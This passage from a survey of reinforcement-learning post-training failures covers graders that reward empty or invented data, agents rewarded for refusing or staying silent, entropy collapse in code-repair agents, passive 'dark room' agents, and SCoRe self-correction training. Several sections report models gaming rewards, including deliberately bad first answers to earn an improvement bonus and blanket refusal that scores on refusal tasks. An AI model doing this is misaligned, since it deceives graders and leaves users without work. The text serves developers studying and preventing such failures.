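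Giving credit only for valid submissions, as Shao and colleagues recommend, would have prevented the perfect mark for the missing chapter summary. But a check that covers only the format is weak. Zhang and colleagues submitted an empty data file with tidy metadata and a tidy log to ComtradeBench, their own data-collection benchmark, and its original grader gave it 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. A bug-finding model could exploit a similar weakness if it is rewarded for an unchecked verdict that the code is correct. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ComtradeBench grader with one that compares the submitted records with the true ones and gives both the empty and the invented files zero.

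A gate can also be too strict. Yano and colleagues found that some models, including Kimi-K3, sent the Japanese customer JSON, a structured data format, instead of ordinary sentences because the original prompt told them to write in JSON. The study's scoring counts this as failure, so it may understate what those models can do. In training, the developer should correct the prompt before penalizing the output.

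Even a gate and an evidence check leave one easy policy, which is to look up the reservation and then refuse whatever it contains. Pairing each refusal task with a nearly identical one that requires action makes this policy fail half the time. The two customers can send the same message, with the only difference being a database field that marks one ticket as refundable. Im's classification of outcomes shows the four possibilities. When a task calls for a change, the agent either acts correctly or misses the action, and when it doesn't, the agent either refuses correctly or makes a premature change. (Im's rule looks only at database changes, so it too would count a silent agent as refusing correctly.)

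The table compares four policies on such a pair under the original τ-bench reward. The agent in the last row is assumed to decide correctly 80% of the time, independently on each task.

| Policy | Refusal task | Action task | Average | Reward only if both are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never replies | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refuses every request | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grants every request | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
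| Looks up the fare, then decides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Averaging the reward over the pair may not be enough for a weak agent. If it refuses correctly 60% of the time but completes only 5% of the actions, it scores an average of 0.325 when it tries, but 0.5 when it stays silent. The evidence check fixes this by giving silence a score of zero on both tasks, though an agent that looks up the fare and always refuses would still score 0.5. Rewarding the agent only when it gets both tasks right would reduce that score to zero too, but the weak agent would then succeed on only 3% of pairs, and most groups would contain no success to learn from. A developer could start with the average and the evidence check, give the agent easier action tasks until it completes most of them, and only then require it to get both tasks right.

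## Code-repair agents that stop trying when almost nothing succeeds

An agent that almost never succeeds learns little, even from a sound grader. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), also the source for the search agent that drifted into searching too much, describes a run that failed for this reason. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public code repositories. The agent ran shell commands in a container with no internet access, edited files and submitted a repair. It received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests then passed and 0 otherwise. The run used plain GRPO and updated all of the model's weights, with no KL anchor and no bonus for varied output.

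Within 30 steps, the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats. For a choice between two tokens, 0.42 corresponds to probabilities of 85% and 15%, and 0.03 to about 99.5% and 0.5%. The outputs shrank to about four tokens, too few for a repair, but the job kept running without an error.

Verma blames the combination of a binary reward, a low solve rate and symmetric clipping. GRPO's clip limits increases and decreases in a token's probability to the same proportion, typically 20%. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in one update, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. Unusual actions gain probability slowly even when they succeed, and common ones soon take nearly all of it.

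The reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the four-token output, although Verma also describes it as a retreat to something safe. That output and a failed repair both earned 0, so any chance of success made trying the better choice. The model's outputs lost their variety before it became competent. Once every output was four tokens long, every reward was zero, and there was no KL anchor to pull the model back.

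Chance may partly explain a single run like this. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* describes an agent with a binary reward that completed 36% of its tasks with one random seed and produced severely degenerate output with another. But a later version of Verma's run also collapsed, after about 20 steps.

### How little a rare success teaches

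Suppose an agent succeeds on 1% of its attempts and GRPO samples eight rollouts per task. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. When they all fail, every task reward in the group is zero and the task reward contributes no gradient, so the agent can learn how to repair bugs from only about one group in thirteen.

When no rollout in a group succeeds, any other term in the reward decides what the agent learns, because GRPO magnifies small differences when they are the only ones in the group. If seven rollouts each lose 0.01 for a failed edit and the eighth stops at once, the update reinforces stopping as strongly as it would a lone success. If most groups without a success looked like this, about twelve groups would reinforce stopping for every one that reinforced repairing. Small penalties for length or bad formatting can have the same effect. Verma's first run had no such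 penalties, so they cannot explain its collapse, but many other set-ups include them.

Regularization can also outweigh the task gradient. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGEN-2* that entropy measures only the variety of responses to the same input. An agent can keep that variety while giving much the same boilerplate to every input, a failure that *RAGEN-2* calls template collapse. According to the paper, when rewards for one input barely differ, the task gradient weakens, and regularization that ignores the input erases the differences between responses to different inputs. An entropy monitor would miss this collapse, though it would have caught Verma's. Across tasks, final performance correlated far more strongly with a measure of how well responses can be matched to their inputs than with entropy.

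### A stable run that still learned nothing

Verma revised the run five times. One of the additions, Clip-Cov, leaves the tokens that contribute most to falling entropy out of the update.

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain GRPO, binary reward | Collapsed within about 30 steps |
| 2 | KL anchor and Clip-Cov | Survived, with oscillating entropy |
| 3 | Stronger settings for both | Stable entropy, declining reward |
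| 4 | Different averaging of the loss, partial credit | First stable reward, early overfitting |
| 5 | More tasks, constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18–22 |
| 6 | Falling learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, ten-turn limit | Stable for 146 steps, no new repairs |

Most versions changed several things, although Verma presents the sequence as one change per version. The sequence therefore shows that the final combination kept the run from collapsing, but not which parts were necessary.

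Partial credit in the later versions depended on features such as output length, the number of commands and whether the agent changed any code. This gave rollouts in the same group different rewards and so produced a gradient, but Verma concludes that the gradient pointed towards activity and away from repair. Running commands that leave the bug in place is still a no-op. The figures from the last version support Verma's conclusion. The mean reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the highest reward was about 0.37. If these figures describe the same rollouts, those that passed a test contributed at most 0.05 × 0.37 ≈ 0.02 to the mean, and about nine tenths of the reward went to rollouts that passed no test.

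### Dense rewards as a substitute

Two students tested rewards for intermediate steps on a much smaller scale in a university course project. They froze a 7-billion-parameter code model and trained a 6,729-parameter controller to choose the next step from eight options, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. With a reward of 1 for stopping when the tests passed, the controller hardly changed, and its entropy ended at 94.7% of the value for random choice.

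The students then added eight small rewards and penalties meant to encourage careful testing. In four of five runs, the controller solved 80–90% of a small sample of problems early in training. Later it ran tests on 31% of steps, compared with 8–9% under the other rewards, and rarely chose to stop. At the end, the controller solved none of the 29 held-out problems in any of the five runs.

The frozen controller is weak evidence about what happens when success is rare, because choosing steps at random already solved 48% of the problems. Training also lasted only about 4,000 steps, and the learning rate fell to zero. The failure under the dense reward is more convincing because it happened in every run, although the students tried only one set of bonuses. A single call to the code model solved 79%, slightly more than the best controller, so a controller could add little.

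A reward for accurate predictions seems harder to exploit than a bonus for running tests. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave one to agents on ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the step earned 0.1 times the change in score since the previous step. Solving the task earned 10. Over an episode the changes cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so they can alter the total by at most 0.1. (The 1999 theorem does not apply, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state.)

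With a 4-billion-parameter model, the results at the end of training were:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse. It did not make the prediction reward useful, since the agent did about as well without it.

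Wang's software computed the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from every step of a group's four rollouts, up to 200 rewards in total. If one rollout solves the task, its reward of 10 dominates the standard deviation. If all four fail, nearly all the variation comes from the prediction reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so the prediction reward's weight of 0.1 then makes almost no difference.

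Advantages in the failed groups reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. Reducing the weight to 0.01 left them about as large, and that run also collapsed.

This also suggests why the agent stopped exploring. When predictions are nearly perfect, an action can hardly raise the score, but entering an unfamiliar place can still lower it, so staying put is the safe choice. Staying put leads to fewer successes, and therefore to more groups in which only the prediction reward matters. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate peaked at 34.4% at training step 25, first fell to zero at step 85 and ended at 1.0%, while its prediction accuracy reached 100%.

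An agent with high accuracy and zero success could be passive, or it could be wandering through familiar rooms. To find out which, Wang replayed twelve episodes with a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and twelve with a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed agent was passive. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so a penalty for invalid actions would have favoured the passive agent. The replay covered only the smallest model, though the larger ones ended with the same perfect accuracy, full-length episodes and almost no success.

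The collapse was also hard to reverse. When Wang removed the division from the training of an agent that had already collapsed, the agent solved nothing in 50 further steps. Training with groups of eight and sixteen also collapsed. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of similar variance, success fell to 23.4% but the agent did not get stuck, which suggests that complete collapse requires a reward the agent can influence.

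Most of Wang's variants were single runs, all on one family of models and with a quarter of the usual training budget. The main result is still fairly secure because the collapse occurred at three model sizes, with a second seed and in a simulated online shop, and the 50-point gap is far larger than the noise in the tests. Wang also registered predictions before the runs finished, including some that turned out wrong. An earlier study, *RAGEN* (2025), described a similar collapse as an "Echo Trap", but, as Wang notes, it included no controlled test of whether a dense reward caused the collapse.

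### Making success less rare

Training on easier tasks directly addresses the shortage of successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never found one, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation left its success rate at zero. So did two methods that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers.

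The step-scoring methods failed because they estimate the value of a partial solution by completing it several times and counting successes. If no completion succeeds, every partial solution has a value of zero and no step scores higher than another. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to complete the partial solutions. About half the steps received a nonzero score, but the trained model still solved nothing and often filled its output with repeated words or characters.

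They next filled half of the training set with easier graphs, which had five branches of five nodes, and left the algorithm unchanged. Success on the hard graphs rose from zero to about 85%. Training on the easier graphs alone raised it to about 65%. The choice of easier graphs mattered. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, and with paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither method solved any hard graphs. A mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so a developer need not know the right difficulty in advance. These results come from one small model on one artificial task, and the model could already solve some of the easier graphs.

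Training for code repair might start with bugs confined to one function, then move to bugs that span several files. Verma suggests a similar order, starting with single shell commands, but does not report testing it on SWE-bench.

Another remedy, which follows from the diagnosis in *RAGEN-2*, is to train only on prompts whose rollouts differ in reward. Wang tried something close to this by dropping every group in which all rollouts failed. With the prediction reward still in place, success rose from 1.0% to 39.6%, about ten points below ordinary GRPO without that reward. The trainer would have to measure variance in the task reward alone, because the failed groups in Wang's collapsed runs varied considerably in total reward for reasons unrelated to the task. Selecting on total reward could therefore have kept the groups that caused the collapse.

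Selection also takes many rollouts when success is rare, and it finds no usable groups when the solve rate is zero. At a 1% solve rate, finding 32 groups of eight rollouts with at least one success each takes about 410 prompts, or 3,300 rollouts.

Supervised warm-up, in which the model first learns from examples of good attempts, should make successes more common from the start. Raising the solve rate from 1% to 10% would increase the share of groups of eight with a success from 8% to 57%. But Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left warm-up out, and neither Verma nor Wang measured its effect separately, so its benefit here is a calculation. (Self-correction training also begins with a warm-up stage, for a different reason.)

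Wang tested supervised learning during reinforcement learning by training the agent to reproduce the correct predictions instead of rewarding it for them. Over three seeds, success on a separate test of 140 games averaged 59.5%, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO. The content of the predictions does not explain the gain, since training on random words reached 87.1% in one run. With an 8-billion-parameter model, success collapsed to zero in two of three runs trained on the correct predictions. These results are some reason to be careful about adding supervised training during reinforcement learning, but they provide little evidence about a warm-up on complete solutions.

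The measured effects are:

| Remedy | Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in easier tasks | Graph search | 0% | About 85% |
| Train on easier tasks only | Graph search | 0% | About 65% |
| Remove division by the standard deviation | ALFWorld with prediction reward | 1.0% | 51.6% |
| Drop groups with no success | ALFWorld with prediction reward | 1.0% | 39.6% |

The percentages are not comparable across settings. The ALFWorld remedies recovered performance that a harmful reward had destroyed, and leaving out that reward gave 49.5%. Training on the easier tasks was the only remedy that gave a model a new ability. It is the best-supported choice when success is close to zero. Selection by task-reward variance is more useful once some prompts produce both successes and failures.

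None of these remedies penalizes stopping, which is the right response when, for example, someone has already fixed the reported bug. But selection by variance also removes tasks on which every rollout succeeds. Once an agent reliably leaves already-fixed bugs alone, those tasks would drop out of training, and the agent might start making needless edits as it practised repairs. A developer who selects prompts this way should keep some already-fixed bugs in the regular evaluation.

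## Self-correction training that leaves the first answer unchanged

Verma's code-repair agent learned little because it almost never succeeded. A model that already gets about half its answers right can instead become passive because changing an answer risks spoiling a correct one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and proposed a training method, SCoRe, to solve it.

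The models attempt each problem twice. After the first answer, the model receives an instruction to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. During training, a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. At test time the model gets no such feedback, so it has to work out for itself whether its answer needs changing.

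Before self-correction training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers. This raised accuracy on the second attempt to 54.2%, 1.8 points above the first attempt. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts. It no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any right ones wrong.

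They then used reinforcement learning and rewarded only the second answer, expecting it to become more accurate than the first. Instead, accuracy on the training problems rose for both attempts, staying within roughly 50% to 60%, and the gap between them did not grow. The model also soon changed its answer less often. In the published version, Kumar and colleagues plot this frequency without giving exact values. The lowest mark on the axis is 20%, so the model probably still changed some answers, but the changes brought no net gain.

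### Why repeating the answer wins

Consider two policies at the end of training on 100 problems. One answers every problem correctly on the first attempt and repeats its answer when asked to revise. The other answers half the problems correctly on the first attempt and corrects the rest when asked to revise.

| Policy | First answers right | Second answers right | Reward for second answers only | Reward for both |
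|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a good first answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Corrects a poor first answer | 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 |

The two policies tie if only second answers count, and the first policy scores higher if both count. A third policy that answers everything correctly and can also correct mistakes would earn the same 200 as the first policy, because it would have no mistakes to correct. The ability to correct mistakes is useful on new problems, where some first answers will be wrong, but the training reward does not measure it.

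The untrained model's results suggest that training settles on repetition because copying the first answer earns more reward from the start. Copying would have been right 52.6% of the time and revising was right 41.4% of the time, a difference of 0.112 reward per problem. When revising, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10% of its wrong ones. At those rates, revising every answer raises the average reward only if fewer than about 24% of first answers are right. Training makes revising even less worthwhile because it improves the first answers.

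This is a case of premature settling, because training discourages changes before the model has learned which answers to change.

### SCoRe's two stages

Stage I trains the second attempt while holding the first close to the base model. It maximizes the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ · KL(first-attempt policy ‖ base model's first-attempt policy)

where y₂ is the second answer and r is its reward. The weight β₂ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. A weaker KL anchor, with a weight of 0.01, also applied to both attempts.

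If first answers stay at 52.6% accuracy, a model that copies them also scores 52.6% on the second attempt, so any gain has to come from changing answers. The constraint also leaves the model wrong first answers to practise correcting. In the training curves, Stage I kept the model changing its answers and produced a much wider gap between the attempts than ordinary training did.

Stage II starts from the resulting model and trains both attempts. Each answer earns its own reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

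bonus = α · (r(y₂) − r(y₁)), with α = 10

Only the 0.01 anchor remains in the Stage II objective. The rewards for the four possible outcomes, before the anchor, are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

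### Results on mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. They tested Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems.

| Test and model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
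| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer mistakes to correct, and it corrected 14.5% of them, up from about 10%. Still, on mathematics it mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, which is warranted inaction. On HumanEval, 7.3 points of the 9.2-point improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

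The code results also show why the model needs to practise on its own mistakes. The supervised method repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, and SCoRe repaired 60.6%. But when the models revised their own HumanEval answers, the supervised method lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, while SCoRe raised it by 12.2.

Revising answers also improved accuracy more than sampling additional ones. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, sampling all of them independently and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half for first answers and half for revisions of those answers raised it by 10.5.

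The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| First attempt trained alone | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Supervised learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Training on revision matters, since the model trained only on first attempts still did worse when it revised. The evidence that each part of the method matters is weaker. The full method's net gain of 4.4 points comes from 29 wrong answers corrected and 7 correct answers made wrong. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, so differences of about two points between versions could be partly due to chance. Revision still helped a little when either Stage I or the bonus was removed, so neither seems to be the only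 thing preventing collapse.

A model that keeps its correct answers after a neutral instruction may still give them up when someone argues against them. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, applied SCoRe to two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and had other models challenge their answers. SCoRe improved the first answers, but the models gave up correct ones at nearly the same rate as the untrained models. Depending on the challenger, that rate was 17–61% for Qwen and 25–83% for Gemma.

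Abbasloo and Cheng instead trained each model to argue against its own answer, judge the argument and then answer again. Their reward subtracts 0.5 for abandoning a correct answer and 0.5 for rejecting a valid correction. Penalizing only abandoned correct answers would have encouraged the model never to change its answer. Averaged over eleven challengers, the share of correct answers abandoned was 25.3 percentage points lower for Qwen and 36.1 points lower for Gemma than under the other training methods.

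### Earning the bonus with a bad first answer

SCoRe's bonus seems to encourage reward hacking. A model that can answer correctly gets a total reward of 2 for giving the right answer twice, but 11 for giving a wrong answer first and then the right one.

Kumar and colleagues prevent this by setting the discount factor γ to zero, so the tokens of each attempt earn credit only from that attempt's reward. A deliberately wrong first answer loses the reward of 1, and the bonus reinforces only the tokens of the second answer. The 0.01 anchor also limits changes to the first answer, but it is too weak to be the main protection against a bonus of 10.

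Separate credit also means that, on average, the bonus does not specifically reward correction. The first answer is fixed by the time the model writes its second, so subtracting 10 · r(y₁) takes away the same amount whatever the second answer is. Like any such baseline, it leaves the average update unchanged. The rest of the second attempt's reward is 11 · r(y₂), so the average effect of the bonus is to give the second attempt eleven times its original weight, whether the task is to correct a wrong answer or keep a right one. Updates from small batches may differ from this average, so a run with a plain elevenfold weight would be a useful comparison.

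With a discount factor above zero, the first attempt would also receive part of the second attempt's reward. Its return would be

r(y₁) + γ · [r(y₂) + α · (r(y₂) − r(y₁))] = (1 − γα) · r(y₁) + γ(1 + α) · r(y₂)

If γα is greater than 1, a right first answer lowers the return. With γ = 0.8 and α = 10, the first attempt would get a return of 1.8 if both answers were right and 8.8 if only the second were right. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which changes these returns to 1.8 and 1.6. Failing on purpose then lowers the return, but correction has no advantage either. The model again stopped correcting its answers.

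(The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the matching reward for a right first answer, so nothing guarantees that the best policy stays the same.)

Later studies that rewarded both attempts together did produce deliberate failures. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a model trained to write code that reproduces a chart deliberately produced extremely poor first versions when given a bonus of only 0.1 for improvement. Adding half of the first version's score to the reward partly stabilized training. If the original total was r(y₂) + 0.1 · (r(y₂) − r(y₁)), a better first version lowered the total reward for any given second version. *PAG* (2025) reports a similar failure in a model that also judged its own answers. Without a reward for the first answer, the model gave arbitrary answers that were easy to judge wrong.

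Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that rewarding only the improvement from the first answer to the second, r(y₂) − r(y₁), often led a model to make its first answer worse. They added 0.5 · r(y₁), so the reward became r(y₂) − 0.5 · r(y₁). This is still 1 when the model corrects a wrong first answer and only 0.5 when both answers are right. Yet first-attempt accuracy rose in their main run, perhaps because a small model cannot easily learn to fail first without harming its second answer. A more capable model might learn to give a wrong first answer and then correct it.

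Abbasloo and Cheng's reward also covers the whole exchange, but it does not have this loophole. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer earns 1, and a correct judgment of the opposing argument earns 0.4, so a model that keeps a right answer can earn 2.4. A right final answer earns 2 instead of 1 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. A model that starts with a wrong answer can therefore earn at most 2.4, so it gains nothing by getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

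### Models that rarely change their answers

Stage I depends on the model being able to change its second answer without changing its first. Cho and colleagues found that some small models cannot do this. When they applied the Stage I objective to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the KL term for the first answer grew very large and the reward fell to zero.

They attribute the collapse to copying. When its second answer was wrong, Qwen had left its first answer almost unchanged 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When a model copies its first answer, an update that changes the second answer tends to change the first as well. The KL term penalizes that change, so the constraint meant to separate the two attempts keeps both from changing.

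Two further runs support this explanation. Removing the first-attempt KL term prevented the collapse. So did fine-tuning the model beforehand to give a different second answer, even with β₂ at 0.25. But Llama-3.2-1B, which left its answer unchanged in 99% of such cases, eventually collapsed even without the KL term. Cho and colleagues suspect this happened because the pass-or-fail reward gives a weak model few successes to learn from.

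Their own method drops the first-attempt KL term. It scores each program by the share of unit tests it passes and puts those scores into the formula r(y₂) − 0.5 · r(y₁). On MBPP, the trained Qwen model scored 45.0% at the first attempt and 54.2% at the second. It changed 11.0% of the answers from wrong to right and 1.8% from right to wrong. When trained with a pass-or-fail reward in the same formula, it scored 51.2% at the second attempt. The share-of-tests reward rises only when the program passes more tests, unlike the partial credit in Verma's runs.

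The full method did not always gain the most from revision. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, revision added 12.2 points for the full method and 19.0 for a version that trained only the second attempt, using stored first answers. The full method still had higher final accuracy, 60.4% against 55.4%, because its first answers were better. With Llama, revision added only 2.2 points.

*MM-ReCoder* also supports training revision first. When its developers trained each turn separately, the model repeated its first output in 63% of samples and improved by an average of only 0.05%. When they trained only the second turn and then both turns together, the model kept a strong ability to correct itself and scored higher than with any other strategy they tried. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses two stages, but it trains the first answer and the model's check of that answer before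 it trains revision.

Results on Korean mathematics also suggest that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary GRPO, so their study does not test SCoRe. For each of two benchmarks, they took 100 problems that a model had failed and gave its wrong solutions to the GRPO-trained version. They repeated the experiment with models they had first fine-tuned on solutions containing corrections, written in a mix of English and Korean. The table shows how often each model corrected itself.

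| Model | GSM8K, GRPO only | GSM8K, fine-tuned first | MATH, GRPO only | MATH, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to reason in Korean before reinforcement learning can help much. But their fine-tuning examples also showed how to correct a mistake, so practice at correction may account for part of the improvement. The researchers attribute Qwen3's low rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to its ability to solve most of them without revising anything.

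Training on examples of corrections does not always help. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter code model to repair its failed programs using the error messages. They used supervised learning for the repairs and GRPO for writing new programs. The model repaired 4 of 34 failed programs (11.8%) before training, 2 of 33 after the first round, and 3 of 36 after the sixth. These counts are too small to show a reliable decline, and a shorter run with weaker regularization reached 13.9%.

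They do show that error messages alone were not enough. The model was trained on another successful attempt at the same problem or the benchmark's reference solution, which was not necessarily a repair of the program it had just written. In this respect the training resembled the supervised pairs that Kumar and colleagues had found inadequate. It did not test SCoRe, which rewards a model for revising its own answers.

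A developer can check whether SCoRe is likely to work by sampling two attempts per problem before training and counting how many answers change, how many are corrected and how many go from right to wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected 4.6% of MATH problems, or about six in a batch of 128, while Qwen2.5-1.5B corrected 1.4% of MBPP problems, or about two. A model that seldom changes its answers probably needs to learn to revise before Stage I begins. Fine-tuning prevented Qwen's collapse, so this preparation can keep training stable. But that fine-tuning deliberately overfitted the model to MBPP, so the result does not show that the model will correct new mistakes well.

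## Agents that stop asking questions, calling tools or helping a partner

In SCoRe, a program scores the revised answer, so the model gets its reward for a successful correction immediately. An agent that asks a user a question, searches the web or messages another agent gets a reward only if it makes good use of the reply in a later turn. If it uses replies badly, it has little reason to seek them, and it may stop before it learns to use them.

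### Questions that bring in no information

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained agents on tasks that require them to gather information first. Rewards rose during training, but the agents' questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. The researchers call this information self-locking.

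In one task, the agent must work out a user's hidden preferences by asking the user to compare two items on a few chosen attributes. The researchers count a comparison as informative only if each item is better on at least one of those attributes. If one film has both the better plot and the better music, nearly everyone will prefer it, so the answer reveals little. In a second task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. Here the researchers measure how many new clinical facts each question reveals.

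A passive agent might ask poor questions, or it might ask good ones and ignore the replies, so Zou and colleagues separately measured how well the agent used replies. In the preference task, they checked whether the agent's estimate moved closer to the user's true preferences after each reply. In MediQ, the agent scores every candidate answer, and they checked whether the correct answer's score rose relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

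They then replaced everything the patient said with "unknown":

| Agent in MediQ | Real replies | Only "unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 30.5% | 10.8 points |
| After training | 61.0% | 55.5% | 5.5 points |

The trained agent did better with no information from the patient than the untrained agent did with real replies, so most of its improvement must have come from something other than the replies, such as a better reading of the opening case description. It also kept its first judgment more often. That alone doesn't prove that training made the agent too passive, because an agent that gets more from the opening description needs fewer replies.

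A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zou and colleagues kept the sequence of questions fixed and varied whether the agent or a better interpreter, such as a hand-written rule or a stronger model, read the replies. Informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward when the better interpreter read the replies. The questions were useful, but the training signal didn't reflect this because the agent made poor use of the replies.

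### Why neither skill improves alone

Suppose an agent must choose between two equally likely diagnoses. Asking for one fact and using it properly would raise its success rate from 50% to 90%.

| Chance of asking for the fact | Chance of using it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50.4% |
| 80% | 10% | 53.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 53.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 75.6% |

Raising either skill from 10% to 80% adds only 2.8 points while the other stays at 10%. Raising the second skill to 80% afterwards adds 22.4 points. An agent trained only on the final outcome is at first rewarded just for the small gain, which noise can easily hide. If each question also reduced the reward by 0.05, an agent that uses the fact only 10% of the time would do better not to ask, since asking raises its chance of success by only 0.04.

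Zou and colleagues prove a more general version of this for small updates to the model. One update can improve the agent's questions by at most an amount proportional to its current ability to use replies. It can improve the agent's ability to use replies by at most a weighted sum of its current abilities to ask questions and use replies. An agent that starts out poor at both therefore needs many updates to escape. The proof relies on several assumptions about how the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, and it shows that escape is slow but does not show that it is impossible.

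### Moving credit within a rollout

Their remedy, AREW, leaves the reward alone and changes how training distributes credit among the steps of a rollout. It labels a question +1 if it draws out useful evidence and −1 if it doesn't. It can also label the agent's update after each reply, according to whether the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose or fell. If a rollout has P positive labels and N negative ones, the new advantage of each step is

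A + λ/P for a step labelled +1, and A − λ/N for a step labelled −1

where A is the original advantage and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Consider a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.58, two informative questions and three uninformative ones. With λ = 0.6, the informative questions get −0.28 each and the others −0.78. Training still discourages the failed attempt, but it discourages the useful questions much less. If the original advantage is zero, the informative questions get +0.3 and the others −0.2, so the agent can learn from a rollout that the outcome reward would have ignored.

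AREW's adjustments add up to zero, and it applies them only when a rollout has labels of both kinds. If every question in a rollout is useless, AREW makes no adjustment. The method can therefore help an agent that still asks good questions now and then, but not one that has stopped asking them completely.

Zou and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that estimates the baseline with a second model instead of a group of rollouts. They also observed self-locking under GRPO. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, including those on two tasks in which the agent helps a user find a fault.

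| Task | Untrained | PPO | AREW on questions | AREW on questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes | 15.0% | 24.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Preferences, three attributes | 10.0% | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |
| MediQ | 39.0% | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Fault-finding, easy | 24.3% | 37.3% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| Fault-finding, hard | 13.3% | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |

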